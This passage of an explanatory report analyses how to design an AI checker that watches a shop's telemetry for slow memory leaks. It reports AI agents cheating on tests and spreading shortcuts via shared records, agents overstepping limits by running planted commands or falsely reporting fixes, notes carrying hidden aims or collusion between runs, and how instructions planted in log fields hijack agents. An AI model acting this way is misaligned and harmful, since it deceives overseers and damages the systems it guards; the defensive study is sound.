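Some exposure will remain, because the checker needs to know what the engineers did to distinguish a leak from a planned change. Reading history therefore weakens the protection that came from not knowing it, and carefully selecting what the checker reads restores only part of that protection.

### The pressure to add powers

A company that starts with a read-only checker may not keep it read-only. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only give information will lose out to systems that act. The first reason is economic, since people want results more than advice, and a human who has to approve each step becomes the slowest part of the process. If human approval takes half the total time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed.

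This argument is strong for sudden failures but weak for slow drift. If the checker finishes at three in the morning and the engineer reads its report at nine, the shop's leak adds an eighth of a percentage point in those six hours, and the crash is still more than a month away. An automatic repair would save some labour but make little difference to whether the shop stayed open.

Gwern's second reason is that agents are better at finding things out. An agent can choose which data to examine, decide when it has seen enough, and learn to use long-term memories and large databases. Because it can always do nothing, it should never do worse than a passive tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The shop's checker is some evidence for this, because it found the start of the leak only by making a follow-up query.

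But choosing which readings to request is a very limited form of agency. It doesn't require permission to restart programs, keep private notes or write to the store. Gwern's comparison is also about performance, and an agent that can do everything a tool can and more can also cause more kinds of harm. Gwern notes that Drexler expects specialised tools to outcompete agents economically despite the benefits of agency.

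*A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes growing interest in memory that persists across sessions, and both AWS and Microsoft already sell it. Drexler agrees that lasting models of the world and accumulated skills will be valuable for complex tasks, but he argues that they require only continuity of knowledge, not a continuous "self" with an interest in its own survival. For drift detection, the company can meet much of the demand for memory with a better trend store. It can extend the history, improve the change log and add metrics without letting the checker keep anything.

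The checker might also recommend that it be given more powers. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that when a tool has to find the best plan for a goal within its owner's resources, that plan may be to let the tool act, because it is one of those resources and perhaps the most capable. If the shop's owner asks how to prevent all future crashes, the checker might sincerely answer that it should be allowed to restart any program that leaks memory. Asking whether memory use has risen since September leaves much less room for such a recommendation.

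Human review can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it because, as Gwern points out, people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. An engineer who has read three hundred reports of normal memory usage may not read the next one carefully, and then the limit on actions protects the shop much less than it seems to. Test faults also help, because they show whether the engineer still notices a warning. Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, so the company should decide on each new power separately, whatever it already allows the checker to read.

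### Replaying a verdict

Replay was simple when a run's whole input was one reading and a short prompt. A checker that reads history can still be replayed, but only if the company saves more:

- the version of the model and its settings
- the prompt and every query, with the version of any program that calculated statistics
- the data that each query returned that night

Saving the query without the data isn't enough, because the store may receive late readings or delete old ones afterward. In the CloudWatch example, late readings lowered an average from 5 to 4. Short series can be copied in full, since they take up almost no space. For larger inputs, the store can instead record when each value arrived and keep the old value whenever it makes a correction. An engineer can then retrieve the readings as they stood at a given time, for as long as the store keeps them.

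A language model may give different answers to identical input, so the engineer learns little from a single replay. If the engineer repeats the run twenty times and gets nineteen warnings, the original warning was probably typical of the model. If only eleven runs give a warning, the verdict was close to a coin toss, and the engineer should rely on the statistics.

Replay also lets engineers test what caused a verdict. Drexler notes that researchers who save a system's state and record the steps that follow can retrace a path and vary it. He is writing about AI development, but the method suits a checker equally well. An engineer can remove one entry from the change log, run the checker again several times, and see whether it still identifies the same update as the cause.

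A silent change of model also makes verdicts from different months incomparable. Suppose the checker gave warnings about three of the shop's programs in September and nine in October. The programs may have got worse, or the company that hosts the model may have replaced it with a stricter one. The shop can find out by running the current model on September's saved inputs. If it now gives about nine warnings, the model has probably changed. To reproduce the original September verdicts, the shop would need the old model, which the host may have withdrawn. If the model's weights are openly published, the shop can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy.

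This comparison is much easier for a memoryless checker. Each night's input is complete, so the shop can rerun sixty old nights in any order, or all at once. If the checker kept its own notes, each night's input would depend on the previous night's notes, so the shop would have to rerun the nights in sequence. A small difference in the notes on the third night could then change every later verdict.

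## What happens when checkers write to the record they read

The checker described so far can only read the record, but many real agents also add to theirs. AWS's agents can write notes in their attached memory stores, and some AIOps agents repair the systems they inspect. Both are examples of write-back, which is any route by which a checker's output enters the record that later runs read.

### Two routes back

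The output can return as a stored note or verdict, or through readings that a repair has changed:

- Notes: tonight's readings and old notes → tonight's run → new note → store → tomorrow's run
- Repairs: tonight's readings → tonight's run → repair → changed system → new readings → tomorrow's run

With notes, every run follows the same rule:

(v_t, m_(t+1)) = F(x_t, m_t)

Here x_t is the readings on night t, v_t is the verdict and m_t is the stored notes. The rule F keeps nothing between nights, but a fact from the first night can carry over from each night's notes to the next and still affect the verdict on the sixtieth. The sixty runs together then form one process with two months of memory. Hellman and Cover's programs have the same structure, with a few memory states where the checker has notes.

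Repairs are easier to overlook because people don't think of a restart as a note. Suppose the shop's checker is allowed to restart programs and restarts the order program every Sunday because memory usage has risen a little. Apart from the nightly scatter, usage now climbs from 50 to 53 percent each week, then drops back. With only seven readings between restarts, an estimate of the slope has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points a day, nearly four times the leak's actual rate. The restarts keep the shop open, but they also remove the evidence of the leak. If the company withdraws the checker's permission to restart programs, the shop will crash about two months later.

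According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), agents have particular trouble with changing conditions because their own actions can change the environment and create feedback loops. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites an example from earlier medical research, in which pneumonia patients with asthma looked low-risk in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Similarly, a program can look healthy because the checker restarts it every week. The change log should record the date of each restart and the memory usage just before it, and engineers should investigate any program that needs repeated restarts.

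### A computer made of short runs

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) shows mathematically how much a series of runs that keep no memory of each other can do with stored notes. A language model that always gives the same reply to the same input, and can read only a limited amount of text, is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It therefore can't perform some computations. Schuurmans removed this limit by adding a memory that the model could read and write.

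The memory is a list of named entries, one of which holds the next prompt. In each cycle, an ordinary program fetches that prompt, fills in values from other entries and sends it to the model. The program then searches the reply for changes to the memory, such as setting entry 42 to 1, and makes them. The reply can also change the entry that holds the next prompt. The model then starts again with no memory of the previous cycle.

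Schuurmans used this arrangement to imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. The machine had 15 states and two symbols, so he needed to check only 29 prompts. Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, answered all of them correctly without further training. A memoryless checker that writes notes could in principle also carry out any computation by doing a little each night, even though each run is limited.

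Schuurmans wrote the program and the model only carried out its steps, so the result doesn't show that the model has goals, or suggest that a model would write such a program for itself. He also found the behaviour "brittle", because some models failed and he couldn't get reliable results from instructions like "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out that the earlier construction needed a separate program to manage the memory, which weakens the earlier result. It shows that models can do without the extra memory by working on their own growing output. A checker's output stops growing when it reaches its time limit, but the next run can continue the work from stored notes.

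Drexler recognises the same possibility in systems of AI services. He writes that stable, specialised components can be combined into fully general mechanisms, so some combinations could cause unexpected kinds of problems. Linked services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors". He thinks developers can avoid this more easily than they could control an AI agent that modifies itself, but he calls for more research into stable, transparent designs and into how a combination could come to behave like an agent. For the shop, this means testing the checker and its notes together over simulated months, because a one-night test would miss anything that builds up between runs.

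### Earlier verdicts sway later ones

Stored verdicts can skew later ones even when no checker intends it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some trials, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores in these trials. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

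Another of their experiments is closer to the shop's checker. GPT-4.1 classified 441 samples, already correctly labelled by people, from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3 percent when it saw the wrong one. The researchers also attached wrong labels to samples that the older model had got right. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

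If a nightly checker had the same correction rates and each night were an independent attempt, a wrong verdict would last 4.6 nights on average without the earlier label and 8.9 nights with it. In practice, the checker would see mostly the same evidence each night, so errors would probably last longer in both cases.

The experiments used older models, and the effect was weakest for reviewing code, so a current model reading telemetry might be less affected. It's also unclear how much the score itself mattered, because the prompt added an attempt number at the same time. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier information removed the average loss of accuracy in the sorting task but didn't reduce the effect in a scoring task. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave out earlier judgments that the task doesn't need.

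Unlike a random score, a real earlier verdict may be right. But if the readings behind it are still in the store, a later run can re-examine them and reach the same verdict on its own. Keeping an old verdict in the prompt is therefore mainly useful when the evidence behind it has since disappeared.

A model that doesn't see earlier verdicts may judge more strictly on some nights than on others. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) proposes showing the model a scored example from the same category to make its scoring more consistent. The shop could put one confirmed leak and one confirmed false alarm in every prompt. Engineers would choose these examples and keep them fixed, so last night's verdict wouldn't influence tonight's.

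### Shortcuts that spread through a shared record

Later runs can also learn to break rules from a stored record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially for the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which usually marked each piece as accepted or rejected.

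The following results come from separate experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% | 4% with only honest work in the record |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| Its own supposed earlier cheat, marked accepted | 86% | 100% when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's |
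| A new problem and the written notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record |

Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" may act as permission and that the stored code shows agents how to cheat. Both seem to matter. Agents in teams cheated in only 4 of 68 cases when the record was empty and nothing mentioned acceptance. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were also told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

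The shop could have a similar problem. Suppose its checker must report missing readings, but one run fills a gap by repeating the last value, and an automated format check accepts the report. Later runs can see the trick and that it worked if the store keeps the whole report marked "accepted", but not if it keeps only the word "normal". The result for written notes is encouraging because most of the difference disappeared when a new agent received the notes without the earlier conversation. But those notes were about a different problem, while a checker's notes would usually concern the same programs every night.

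Correcting the record afterward may not be enough. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82 percent if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. He leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats would stop cheating from spreading.

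The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. They show that a shared record can spread a shortcut among some models, but not how often a checker would invent one.

### Errors that outlive their notes

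A mistake can also spread without any checker breaking a rule. Suppose one run writes, "The rise in memory may be seasonal, but I haven't compared it with last year." A later run summarises this as "The rise is seasonal", and the next run passes the program because of that summary.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on this kind of failure. When software merges old notes, it can keep a claim but drop the limits on how far anyone should rely on it. One group of researchers found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with its level of authority prevented the unauthorised actions that otherwise followed. In other research, once earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory. Withdrawing the contradicted notes kept the agents accurate.

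Shah and Kathrotia also describe a deliberate attack on a web agent. The agent read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. The attacker never had direct access to the memory, because the agent wrote the entry itself. If outsiders can get text into the shop's logs, a checker that takes notes could copy that text into them, where it would remain after the store deleted the original log entry.

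Text can even spread by getting its readers to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of agents that exchanged messages and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in their files. Some ideas lasted through as many as ten of these handovers, but their content often changed. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but limited at present.

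They also show that an idea passed on with probability p at each contact tends to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary error in the shop's notes. Suppose each run reads the last seven notes, and each wrong note has a 20 percent chance of making any run that reads it repeat the error. While wrong notes are still rare, each one leads to 1.4 more on average, so the error can last for months even if the store deletes every note after a week. If each run reads only the last two notes, each wrong note leads to 0.4 more on average, and the error soon dies out.

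### Messages to later runs

A model might also deliberately write notes to influence later runs. The research on spreading ideas shows that some models can write files that carry an aim into a later session, and that later sessions sometimes adopt it. However, the researchers supplied the original aim, so this is evidence that notes can carry an aim between runs, but not that a checker would start writing such notes on its own.

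Letting checkers write to the record also weakens the protection against collusion that remained while runs couldn't see one another's verdicts, because each run can now read what earlier runs did and expect later runs to read its notes. Drexler adds that collusion is harder when each system has only the information its task requires, but the notes may accumulate information about the company that no single inspection needs.

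Another of Drexler's conditions still helps the shop. Collusion is harder when a single defector can ruin it. To hide a leak for sixty nights, all sixty runs must fail to report it. If each run had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the leak, the chance that none would report it is less than 5 percent. Runs of the same model aren't really independent, so the true chance could be much higher. Passing on a message is easier than hiding a leak, because only one run has to write the message and one later run has to act on it.

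### When a checker gains by changing its own input

Training can create a different problem, in which a system improves its score by changing what it will later have to judge. Krueger and colleagues describe a program that predicts which articles people will click. It can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict. The researchers call such a change auto-induced distributional shift, because the system's own behaviour changes the data it receives.

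They tested this in a simple game with the same rewards as the following version of the shop. An unnecessary restart lowers the checker's score by half a point tonight but raises it by one point tomorrow, because it makes tomorrow's verdict easier. A checker that learns only from tonight's score should never make these restarts, even though always making them would raise its average score.

Simple learning programs behaved as intended and ignored the later benefit. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often sacrificed immediate reward for a later benefit, although each one's training still counted only immediate reward. Selection had favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier actions.

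Shortening the period between selections didn't solve the problem. Even when selection followed every step, a learner that made the sacrifice on one step had probably made it on the previous step too, so it was already receiving the benefit. For a similar reason, a standard method called Q-learning failed the test in three of five trials, even with no selection between learners.

This concern applies to the shop's checker only if the company trains it on live results or chooses between versions by their results across many runs. Such selection doesn't require machine learning. Suppose the company tries ten prompts for a month each and keeps the one with the fewest crashes and false alarms. That prompt may cause the checker to restart every program weekly, or to write notes that lead later runs to agree with it.

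Scoring each night separately won't fix this, because last night's restart can still improve tonight's score. Testing on saved records avoids the problem, because the checker can't change readings that were already recorded. Krueger and colleagues propose another remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. It greatly reduced the problem in their simple tests but didn't work well in a simulated news service. A vendor with hundreds of customers could try it by moving versions of a checker between shops, but a shop on its own has no other shop to swap with.

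### How much each design lets through

The company can reduce these effects by limiting what later runs receive:

| Design | What later runs can receive from earlier ones | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text notes | Explanations, methods and instructions | All the effects described above |
| Fixed verdict codes | One of a few codes each night | An earlier verdict can still sway a later one |
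| Separate store that only people read | Nothing directly | An engineer may copy a mistaken note into the change log |
| No write-back | Nothing from a stored report | Engineers have no searchable history of past verdicts |

In the last two designs, the checker makes no repairs itself. Engineers who act on its warnings will still change the readings, so any useful checker has some effect on its own future input.

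If the checker can store only "normal", "warning" or "cannot judge" each night, each verdict carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Over 365 nights, that is at most about 578 bits, or 72 bytes. A 100-word paragraph takes about 600 bytes. Even if compression reduced it to a fifth of that size, it would still carry more information than a year of verdicts.

The codes would carry much less information if the checker used them honestly. If it marked 98 percent of nights as normal and used each of the other two codes on 1 percent, a year of verdicts would contain only about 7 bytes. To use the full 72 bytes, a checker would have to give all three codes about equally often, which the engineers would notice.

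Small additions can quickly increase the capacity. A confidence score from 0 to 100 can add 6.7 bits a night, more than four times as much as the verdict. A checker that gives a separate verdict on each of a thousand metrics can store almost 200 bytes a night. Designers should therefore add up the capacity of every field that later runs can read, even those that seem too small to matter.

Codes are too short to carry a planted paragraph or a long explanation of a shortcut, but even the single word "normal" may sway the next verdict. For a checker that looks for slow drift, the best default seems to be saving verdicts in a separate store that only people read. This keeps the verdicts out of later runs while giving engineers a history to search and replay.

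### What the shop loses without notes

Notes can help a checker avoid repeating alarms about things engineers already know about. Suppose the backup program uses a lot of memory on the first Sunday of each month, and an engineer has confirmed that this is harmless. A checker without notes may raise the same alarm every month. It may also report the same leak every night while the engineers are fixing it, and they may start to ignore its reports.

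The company can solve much of this without letting the checker write anything it will later read. Engineers can keep a list of known false alarms, recording the program, the expected pattern, the reason and an expiry date for each. The checker reads this list as part of the change log. Entries expire because a harmless pattern can later hide a real fault.

An ordinary program can handle repeated alarms after each run. It compares the new verdict with the open tickets and adds it to any ticket for the same fault. The model reaches its verdict without seeing earlier verdicts, and the engineer still receives only one ticket per fault.

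Sometimes the checker's old explanations will be valuable, for example if several engineers spent a week working out why a strange pattern was harmless. The company could then run the check first without the explanations and then with them, and save both verdicts. If the verdicts differ, an engineer can see what the explanations changed. This requires two runs per check instead of one, so it makes most sense for a few difficult cases.

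### Tracing what passed between runs

If the company does allow notes, it needs to know where each one came from. Shah and Kathrotia propose checking the points where information moves between an agent's prompt, saved history, memory and the outside system, and they identify eight kinds of transfer. For the shop, the most important are reading telemetry, loading old notes, writing new ones, merging notes and taking an action.

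At each transfer, the software around the model saves a short record of what went in, what came out and where it came from. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change breaks the chain. The agent can't edit these records. If an engineer finds that the note "The rise is seasonal" was wrong, they can use the records to trace it to the readings and the run behind it. The records also show which later runs read the note, and so which verdicts to check again.

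Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 sequences of agent steps, half of them with deliberate faults such as lost instructions or notes that had gained too much authority. The full system detected 118 of the 120 faults and raised no false alarms. A common tracing format detected 28 faults and wrongly flagged 42 of the 120 healthy sequences. The full system also identified the step that caused the fault in 118 cases, but in only 58 when the researchers removed the information linking each output to its inputs.

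Recording took little time or storage, with a typical delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer and an average record size of about 500 bytes. These figures cover only checks that don't call a language model. The test also favoured the system, because the researchers built it to detect the kinds of failure they then inserted. They acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live agents.

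Such records can't show that a note is true. A run may cite the right readings, preserve every warning about uncertainty and still mistake a leak for Christmas traffic. Later runs shouldn't read the audit records, because these contain the checker's past output and would give it another way to reach those runs. Engineers can read them when they investigate a verdict, and use the original readings to decide whether the verdict was right.

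## Instructions planted in logs

Visitors to the shop can plant text in its logs without breaking into anything, so keeping the checker's own output out of the record isn't enough to make the record trustworthy.

### How a visitor's text reaches the checker

Suppose a visitor tries to log in to the shop under a name that doesn't exist. The login fails, and the shop's software writes a log entry with the time, the type of error and the name. It keeps the name because an engineer investigating failed logins will want it. But the visitor can type a whole sentence into the name box, and a language model that reads the entry that night will read the sentence too.

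Pasquini and colleagues built their attacks on failed requests like this one, because well-designed software records errors in detail. Their attacker has no password and no access to the logging system. He or she can't alter old entries or change what the software records, and can only cause new entries by using the same public pages as everyone else. An attacker-writable field is a part of a telemetry record whose content an outsider can choose. An entry for a failed request may contain several:

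| Part of the entry | Who chooses it |
|---|---|
| Time, type of error, error code | The shop's software |
| Visitor's network address | The visitor, but only from valid addresses |
| Requested web address | The visitor |
| Page the visitor claims to have come from | The visitor |
| Name of the visitor's browser | The visitor, since a browser can send any text here |
| Username, product number or search term | The visitor |

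Older attacks on logs often broke the format, for example by faking the start of a new entry. Strict formatting rules can stop those attacks but not this one, because the entry is well formed and just has a sentence where a name should be.

Blocking the request doesn't keep its text out of the logs either. A firewall rejects suspicious requests before they reach the shop's programs and logs them for staff to review. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes an attack in which a firewall copied the blocked request into its log word for word, and an AI agent later read the attacker's text there.

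The attacker and the checker don't need to be active at the same time. If an alert starts the checker, the attacker can trigger one by sending enough failing requests. If the checker runs on a schedule, the attacker only has to leave the text in the stored logs and wait for the next run.

A checker that looks for slow drift may give an attacker more chances. A checker that reads one day of logs each night reads a planted entry once, while one that reads the last sixty days may read it on sixty nights. If each reading had an independent 2 percent chance of misleading the model, the chance of at least one success would rise from 2 percent to 70 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because the same model tends to react to the same text in the same way, but reading a long history of raw logs clearly makes the checker less secure.

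The shop's checker can avoid most of this by opening the raw logs only when the numbers look abnormal. But an attacker can partly control when that happens. A few hundred failing requests will raise the error count, and the checker will then open the logs for the hour in which the attacker planted instructions.

### False diagnoses and plain orders

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, and two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to get software installed from a source the attacker controlled, bring back an old version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations of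 application, agent design, model and goal five times, and the attack succeeded in 90 percent of the 180 trials.

The agent's job was to find the cause of the errors and a repair. The planted text supplied a plausible but false cause and a matching repair, without telling the agent to abandon its task. The researchers call this "adversarial reward-hacking" because the attacker supplies a shortcut that lets the agent finish its task with little effort. Part of the attacker's story is also true, because the attacker's own failing requests produce the errors it describes.

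For comparison, the researchers planted ten standard prompt injections of the kind that circulate online, which tell a model to ignore its instructions or to play a character without rules. They tried each one three times on the social network with GPT-4o and ReAct, the easiest combination for the attacker, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6 percent of these runs, ignored it in 42.9 percent, and ran out of steps in the remaining 3.6 percent. These agents were poor at rejecting a wrong diagnosis even though they could reject an order to misbehave.

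The attack succeeded in 96 percent of trials with GPT-4o and 84 percent with GPT-4.1, which more often detected that the planted text did not belong in the log. The success rate was 97 percent on the social network, 92 percent on the online shop and 82 percent on the hotel system, where the attacker could plant text only in the web addresses stored in traces. Web addresses encode spaces and punctuation as other characters, which garbled the planted text.

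An attack can work with just a few planted entries. On the online shop, a hundred requests left about five or six planted entries among a large amount of other telemetry, and the attack still usually worked.

The agents also improved the attacker's story. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the planted text hadn't mentioned, and added it to the false diagnosis. An engineer might trust the rest of this report more because it included correct technical details that no outsider was supposed to know.

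A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair that the attacker wanted, whether or not anyone carried it out. Another language model compared the agent's repair with the one the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no errors. They didn't test how often a human engineer would have approved the repair.

### Runs that nobody triggered

An appendix to the study describes the experiment most similar to the shop's nightly check. The agent started on a schedule, with no alert or ticket, and had to look for anomalies and propose repairs. Pasquini and colleagues used Flash with GPT-4.1, which had been the hardest combination to attack. The attack succeeded in four of five runs on the social network, four of five on the online shop and three of five on the hotel system.

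That makes 11 out of 15 runs, or 73 percent, compared with 82 percent for the same agent and model when an alert started the run. The attack therefore works without an alert, but fifteen runs are too few to show whether the schedule made a difference, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 45 to 92 percent. The appendix is also inconsistent about the attacker's goal, which is the old software version in the text and the untrusted software source in the table.

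The attack in these runs was easy to notice because the researchers sent the same burst of failing requests as before. The agents found a real anomaly and then an explanation for it. A single sentence planted in the logs of an otherwise normal night might have much less effect, because the agents would have no anomaly to explain. The agents examined recent telemetry without comparing it with months of history, so the experiment can't show whether a checker with a good long-term record would be harder to fool.

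### Eight models and the same planted commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 9 and 10 April 2026. The benchmark has 42 records in the style of Amazon's cloud logs, error reports and build output. Of these, 32 contain a planted command and 10 are harmless, for comparison. Each of eight models received every record five times under each of three prompts. The models could issue any command, but the test software intercepted the commands before they ran.

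One prompt invited the model to investigate and fix problems. A second added an instruction to report the findings and not carry out any fixes. The table gives percentages of the 160 trials that each model had with planted commands:

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the injection | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
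| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 8.8 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 21.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 80.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 71.9 | 0 |

The instruction to report cut GPT-4o's rate from 52.5 percent to zero. But the models still had tools for running commands, and Llama used them in 30 percent of trials even though its operator had told it not to. Removing those tools would have been safer than relying on the instruction.

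As in the earlier study, disguise affected whether the attack worked. GPT-4o resisted a crude attack with an obvious override marker in all five trials, but issued the planted command in all five trials when the attack looked like ordinary repair advice and cited an invented company procedure. Devstral also issued a command disguised this way in all five trials, with the justification that the logs documented the solution.

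Some models had trouble even without an attacker. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials with the harmless records, some of which described repairs that staff had already completed. Shah points out that an agent that carries out every command it finds in a log is dangerous even when no one is attacking it.

Shah wrote the attacks by hand and detected dangerous commands by matching them against fixed patterns, which can misclassify some. Because the tested agents could issue any command, the results are an upper limit on the harm for agents with fewer permissions.

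### Noticing an injection without resisting it

A model can recognize that a piece of text is suspicious and still let it change what it does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of 160 trials and never issued the planted command, but it issued some other dangerous command in 31 trials. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with the harmless records. So the planted text probably influenced Sonnet, perhaps by giving it a false idea of the problem, which it then tried to solve in its own way.

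Claude Opus 4.6's results are harder to interpret. It flagged 128 injections and issued dangerous commands in 25 of the attack trials. But it also issued them in 9 of the 50 harmless trials, a slightly higher rate, so the total doesn't show that the attacks made it more likely to do so. About 14 of the 25 commands were exact copies of the planted ones, which is clearer evidence that the attacks influenced it.

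Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, but still issued the rest, which changed a setting on a live system. Kimi K2.5 often resisted the planted command without showing any suspicion. In 160 trials, it issued the command in about 19 and flagged it in 34, so it did neither in at least 107.

The shop therefore can't assume that the rest of a report is reliable because it warns about strange text in the logs. The planted sentence may have influenced the verdict even though the model flagged it.

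Companies often add a separate filter to look for injections before the model reads them. Shah found that Microsoft's Prompt Shield detected 1 of the 32 attacks, the crudest one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source filter from ProtectAI detected one and raised a false alarm on a harmless record. Amazon's filter didn't inspect the results of tool calls, which is how an agent receives its logs. The filters did detect the same attacks when the text arrived without the surrounding log. Timestamps, service names and error messages apparently made the commands look like normal operations.

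Pasquini and colleagues had similar results with their own attacks. Filters from Microsoft and Meta missed all of them, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15 percent. None of the three raised a false alarm. A false diagnosis looks little like the orders to disobey that such filters are trained on. The companies may have improved their filters since, though Google told Shah that its bug bounty programme did not cover bypasses of its safety filters.

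### Attacks on commercial monitoring services

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a startup called Tenet demonstrated attacks through three widely used commercial services. The success rate that SecurityWeek reports came from Tenet, which sells protection against hijacked agents and so benefits when the threat looks serious.

The attack through Cloudflare, which protects websites and routes their traffic, used the blocked request described above. An analyst asked an agent to review the event. The agent followed the instructions in the log, redirected the company's web domain to an address the attacker controlled, and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ten attempts are too few to establish a precise rate, and the article doesn't name the model Claude Code was running. But an analyst who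 relied on the agent's false report would have had no reason to look further.

In the attack through the monitoring service Datadog, an outsider can submit a false alert directly, without needing a failed request. The outsider needs only the Datadog key that a website uses to send telemetry from visitors' browsers. Companies routinely leave these keys where anyone can read them, and Tenet found more than 2,700. When an engineer asked an agent to check for errors, the agent read the false alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away passwords for the company's cloud account.

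Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, has an AI agent called Seer. Tenet submitted a crafted error report containing a false repair, and Seer presented the repair as its own recommendation. A coding agent that relied on Seer then ran the attacker's code.

Tenet also used one AI agent to design an attack on another, with memory switched off for both. The attacking agent learned from each refusal what wording the target was more likely to accept, until an attempt succeeded. A checker that forgets each attempt can't notice on its own that someone keeps trying, and this disadvantage is usually left out of arguments for memoryless checkers. The checker might find the repeated attempts in the logs, but only if it looks for them.

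### How much better current models are

Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer models resist injections much better on the developers' tests. But the available figures vary greatly with the setting and don't measure planted logs separately.

The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 varied greatly by setting. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model gave a success rate of zero over 200 attacks in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1 percent. In Shah's test two months later, the model issued the planted command in 8.8 percent of trials, which a company that had seen only the programming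 result would not have expected.

The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls Opus 5.5 more resistant than Opus 5.

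TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures, from an update of 3 August 2026, for two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the model's instructions, and in an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads through a tool, such as a log. Only indirect attacks are relevant to a checker. They succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. Direct attacks against Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time, so its indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate.

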